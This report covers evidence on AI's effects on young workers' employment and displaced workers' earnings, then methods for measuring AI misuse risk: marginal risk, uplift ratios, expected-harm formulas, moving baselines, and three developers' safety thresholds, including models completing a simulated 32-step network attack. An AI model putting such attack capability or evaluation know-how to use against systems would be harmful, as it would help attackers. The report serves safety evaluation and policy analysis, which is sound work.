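The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The estimate was 16% by November 2025 and 19% in the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are largest where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work.

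The revision also found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100 young people, and 10 move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job.

There may also be other explanations. In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that companies have replaced young employees with freelancers, who send invoices and so don't appear in payroll records. He also objects to treating jobs as sums of tasks and to using chatbot conversations to identify which occupations AI is automating. Christian Gärtner, a management professor whom Casilli quotes, adds that ADP's clients are not typical of American firms and that hiring began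 to drop in late 2022, when AI could hardly have replaced anyone. Firms might have hired too many people in exposed jobs after the pandemic.

In the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues address some of this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They describe the results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Casilli's freelancer theory would hold only if companies had turned young workers into contractors far more often than older ones, and more often in exposed occupations. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

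National surveys, which count freelancers as employed, show less damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in summer 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed makes the rate almost two percentage points higher, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

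These findings and the 19% gap could both be true if some graduates who would have become junior analysts are now working in shops. They would have jobs, but many would earn less and learn less.

In France the adjustment also seems to work through hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hires of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. They also find that fewer contracts have ended, and that firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from other firms in total employment. If hires and departures fall together, total employment can stay the same while newcomers find it much harder to get hired.

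*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. Even without AI, white-collar employment might not have kept growing at its old rate.

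The best evidence of small effects comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

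That result fits the small time savings. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, so output had to grow by only about 3% to keep everyone busy. The finding is reliable for chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but it can't show what happens when an AI agent saves half of working time. Comparing workers who already have jobs could also miss the people firms decide not to hire.

### From an exposed task to a lost job

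Exposure scores alone don't predict employment, though they are easy to misread as forecasts. Banerjee and colleagues separate four stages: a task may be exposed to AI, a firm may adopt AI, the firm may assign the task to it, and employment may change as a result. Suppose 60% of an occupation's work is exposed, half of that is at firms that adopt AI, and those firms hand over half of the exposed work. Then AI does 15% of the occupation's work, and output has to grow by about 18% for employment to stay the same.

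Cost accounts for some of the gap between exposure and use. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied 420 tasks that computer vision could do, such as inspecting products, and modelled how accurate a system would be worth building for a firm. Reasonable accuracy is cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. For a single firm, it was worth automating only the work that accounted for about 11% of the pay for those tasks. The figure was much higher when many firms could share one system, as they do when they buy AI as a service. General-purpose language models are already sold that way, so 11% is probably too low for office work.

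The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks AI affects. Li and colleagues cite evidence from Hampole and others that firms' demand for labour falls when AI affects all of a job's tasks, but can rise when it affects only a few, because workers move on to the rest. That fits radiology, where AI mainly affects the reading of images. Li and colleagues also summarise David Autor and Neil Thompson's theory that if machines take over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work is more expert, so pay rises but fewer people can do it. If machines take over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay falls, as happened in taxi driving when satellite navigation removed the need to learn a city's streets. AI can therefore have opposite effects on two occupations with the same exposure score.

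Beginners also learn by doing the easy parts of a job. Jones suggests that AI did not eliminate radiology but may be closing off entry to many jobs, because it does the routine work that newcomers used to practise on. The article recommends training schemes of the kind its authors run, so they are not neutral, but the entry-level figures are consistent with the warning. According to the Burning Glass report, entry-level jobs made up a 3% to 8% smaller share of postings than usual in industries that use AI widely, but almost the same share as usual across the economy. A firm that saves money by not training juniors may run short of experienced staff ten years later.

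### The people who lose their jobs

Even if total employment does not change, some people may be much worse off. Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs in one town and creates 100 in another. The people who lost their jobs may not be able to do the new ones, or to move.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured such losses in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employers and then left firms that were shedding staff in the early 1980s. Years later, they were still earning about 25% less than if they had kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that losing a long-held job in a mass layoff cost American men the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the rest of their careers, even when unemployment was low, and 2.8 years' worth when it was above 8%.

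Many of those workers came from declining factories, so a 35-year-old accountant might recover better. But J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska estimated in 2023 that technological change explains 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Employers still advertise jobs in a laid-off worker's old occupation, but ask for skills the worker lacks. Many workers then move to lower-paid work that uses their old skills.

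Former call-centre workers show the same pattern. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, better-paid office jobs are still growing, but only 10.8% of workers who leave call centres move into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Growth in software jobs therefore does not compensate most of these workers.

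Layoff counts don't include people who never get hired. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who graduated in recessions started out earning about 9% less than other graduates and took around ten years to catch up. Some caught up by moving to better firms as the economy recovered. That would be harder if AI had permanently reduced the number of junior jobs.

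Saving labour still has real benefits. Most people in rich countries no longer need to farm because machines made food cheap, and a cheaper translation or legal letter helps whoever needs one. The gains could easily be larger than the losses, leaving enough money to compensate the people who lose out. But customers and shareholders receive the gains, and they don't pay displaced workers unless a government or a contract makes them. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that cash payments are not enough and that governments should use revenue from AI's gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education.

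Researchers have to follow individuals for years, instead of counting jobs, to find out which workers end up worse off. Denmark's records allow this because they track each person's pay from one employer to the next. A study could compare the 2030 earnings of everyone who worked in a call centre in 2022 with those of similar people whose work AI had hardly affected.

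## Misuse: marginal risk and a moving baseline

People who use AI to harm others could often have done some of the same harm without it. A fraudster could already write a convincing letter, and a hacker could already read about weaknesses in software. Developers and governments therefore usually ask about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond what people could do without it. This baseline is similar to the "no help" baseline for medical and legal advice, since anyone can use a search engine.

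Without that baseline, a safety test could raise the alarm about facts in any good library. Kapoor and others made this point about *open models*, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The developer can't monitor what people do with a downloaded copy or take it back. In 2024 these models could already give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for finding out what such a model adds:

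1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much harm it does without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against these steps. A provisional analysis using the same steps found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because people without editing skills could use them to make such images and some of the models run on an ordinary phone. Open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software weaknesses, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same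 models.

The second answer depended on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By late 2026 the last assumption was doubtful, so the estimate is no longer fit to reuse. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can easily see which ones to check again.

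Like consequential measures of carbon emissions, marginal risk compares the world with the AI to the world without it. In principle this includes any growth in activity, but researchers often measure how much an AI helps one person with one task, which leaves that growth out.

### How much help one person gets

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this help with an *uplift ratio*:

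uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

An uplift ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The people without AI still have web search and other ordinary tools, since taking those away would make the AI look more dangerous than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI alone. Suppose people score 20 out of 100 without AI, the AI scores 50 by itself, and people using it score 60. The uplift ratio is 3, but most of the gain comes from the model rather than the person's skill.

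Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit real crimes, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and the results may not carry over to real crimes. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. A small study can easily find no significant difference even when the AI helps a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. Anyone who claims a model is safe should have to show that its effect lies within limits set in advance.

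The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has made something possible for people who couldn't do it without AI, and they think it calls for the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is a sensible reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the size of the danger, because it would be the same whether people with AI succeed half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

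The measured uplift can also be infinite by chance. Suppose none of 20 volunteers succeeds without AI and four of 20 succeed with it. If the true success rate without AI were 14%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that all 20 unaided volunteers failed. The true uplift could then be a factor of less than 1.5.

Even a finite ratio doesn't show how many more attacks succeed. A rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million is a fivefold uplift, and so is a rise from 10% to 50%. If people make 100 attempts a year, the first adds almost no successful attacks and the second adds 40 a year.

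### More attempts at the same old attacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula that includes the number of attempts:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. The number of attempts is a form of exposure, like miles driven in the section on errors.

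The table applies the formula to invented figures for attacks on small firms over a year.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | £50,000 | £1 million |
| AI makes attempts cheaper | 3,000 | 2% | £50,000 | £3 million |
| AI also makes them more successful | 3,000 | 3% | £50,000 | £4.5 million |
| AI makes attempts cheaper, but defences improve | 3,000 | 0.5% | £50,000 | £0.75 million |

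In the second row, the harm triples because attackers make three times as many attempts, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed and does no more damage. An uplift study that gave each volunteer one attempt would find a ratio of 1. A study that counted successes per day would do better, but it still couldn't show what happens when one attacker leaves hundreds of AI agents running overnight. To cancel the rise in attempts, defenders would have to cut the chance of success by two-thirds.

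Something like the second row seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC thought that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

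Anyone assessing only whether AI gave attackers a new ability would have found almost no marginal risk here. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne expected more incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale.

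The NCSC's statement doesn't show how much total harm has grown. If criminals who used to work by hand have switched to AI, AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation when attempts have become so much cheaper, but we would need a count of all attacks, with and without AI, to know.

The chance of success may have changed too. A tool that tries every possible weakness is more likely to find the one a firm forgot. This counts as more attempts if an attempt means one try, or as a better chance of success if it means one target, but the total harm is the same either way. In December the NCSC followed up with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title suggests that the agency no longer saw the shift as only a change in the number of attempts.

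Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify the extra harm, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They calculated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would come from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing.

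That result is illustrative. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other values themselves. They also left out any help AI gives to defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the extra low-skill attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The total could also be too low, because the model assumes that AI raises the number of attempts by some fraction of today's number. Agents that work on their own could raise it far more, since the number of attackers would no longer limit the number of attempts.

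For biological weapons they used the same formula but found too little evidence to produce a number. Such an attack needs several steps in a row, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right and a 1% chance of managing the practical work. Its overall chance is 0.5%, and a perfect adviser could only raise it to 1%. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but less so if AI starts to help with the practical work as well.

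### Ten small steps

Marginal risk also depends on the date of the baseline. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some kind of attack by 10% compared with the best model already available. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). A company that rejects any model adding more than 15% would still approve all ten. If it kept the original baseline, it would reject the second model, which brings the total increase to 21%.

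Five companies that each release two models a year would take ten steps in twelve months, and each could truthfully report that its own models had added very little risk.

A moving baseline can hide a large risk. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other's model will be available anyway. Each argument is correct if the other company releases its model, but if both held back, neither model would be available.

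Releasing a model's weights also raises the baseline more permanently than offering access through the company's own servers, because the company can't later restrict copies that people have downloaded.

A fixed baseline avoids the drift but becomes less informative over time. Eventually every new model, even one no better than a model anyone can already download, gives people far more help than they had at the chosen date.

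### What three companies compare their models with

The table shows the baselines that three leading developers use in their published safety policies, according to OpenAI's documents and the comparison that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | None named |
| Google DeepMind | Extra expected harm, no date named | A world without generative AI |
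| Anthropic | "Significant" help, no date named | No threshold |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so rival chatbots released since then don't count as existing tools when OpenAI assesses a new model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same date, but its lowest level has no date. That level covers models that offer little advantage over publicly available information, which grows every year.

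OpenAI judges a model's danger against a fixed date, but the safeguards it requires can change when a competitor acts. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, then judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework had singled out this clause.

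The conditions are stricter than the critics' short quotation suggests, and they prevent OpenAI from simply matching its least careful rival. But OpenAI would judge each adjustment against a world that already contains the rival's model, so several could pass in turn without any one being "meaningful". If every developer adopted the same clause, their safeguards could end up only slightly better than the weakest.

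The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI still used the framework to classify its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asks whether a model would add severe harm from cyberattacks compared with a world without generative AI. Taken literally, that baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a model, because it excludes all generative AI. But the company has also said its framework will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

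The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that would "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make such weapons, and a stricter one for novel weapons. It names no baseline date, so an assessor could reach different answers by comparing the model with a search engine or with a rival's model from last month. The company admits that the wording is a problem and has said that, taken at face value, the threshold for novel weapons would already cover "many models", but that this reading doesn't match the risks it is concerned about.

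By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from the thresholds in its safety policy. Two months later, its Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability High and added safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026), but its policy, which no longer had a cyber threshold, did not require this.

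Anterola and colleagues instead propose a shared minimum standard that would require extra safeguards for any model reliably shown to finish the simulated attack at least some of the time with a fixed amount of computing. This standard wouldn't change with other companies' releases. However, it measures what a model can do rather than how much it adds to existing risk, so it would eventually apply to abilities that everybody has. No existing body has the power to enforce it across companies.

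### What withholding a model prevents

The best defence of a moving baseline is that withholding something people can freely get elsewhere prevents very little harm. Withholding it also turns away security staff who would have used the model to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI's framework makes a version of this argument when it says that a rival's unprotected release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk.

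Suppose a company refuses 1,000 would-be attackers. If 900 of them turn to a rival's model and do just as much harm with it, the refusal prevents only 10% of the harm. If the rival's model is half as useful to them, the refusal prevents all the harm from the 100 who give up and half the harm from the other 900, or 55% of the total. The defence that attackers would go elsewhere therefore depends on whether the alternative is as good, cheap and easy to use. A model with the same test scores may still be a poor substitute if it needs expensive hardware or if its developer bans people who misuse it.

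The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks partly supports both sides. The NCSC attributed the attacks largely to attack tools used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers illegally sell access to models on companies' servers. Attackers who use open models would lose little if a company withheld a model of the same quality. But if open models were as good and as cheap as the restricted ones, there would be little reason to buy access illegally, so the restrictions probably keep something useful from some attackers.

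A developer could publish its estimate against both baselines, for example that a new model adds 10% to the risk from models already available and 160% to the risk in 2021. A company deciding whether withholding this one model would achieve anything needs the 10% figure, while a government deciding whether to limit all the companies at once needs the 160% figure.
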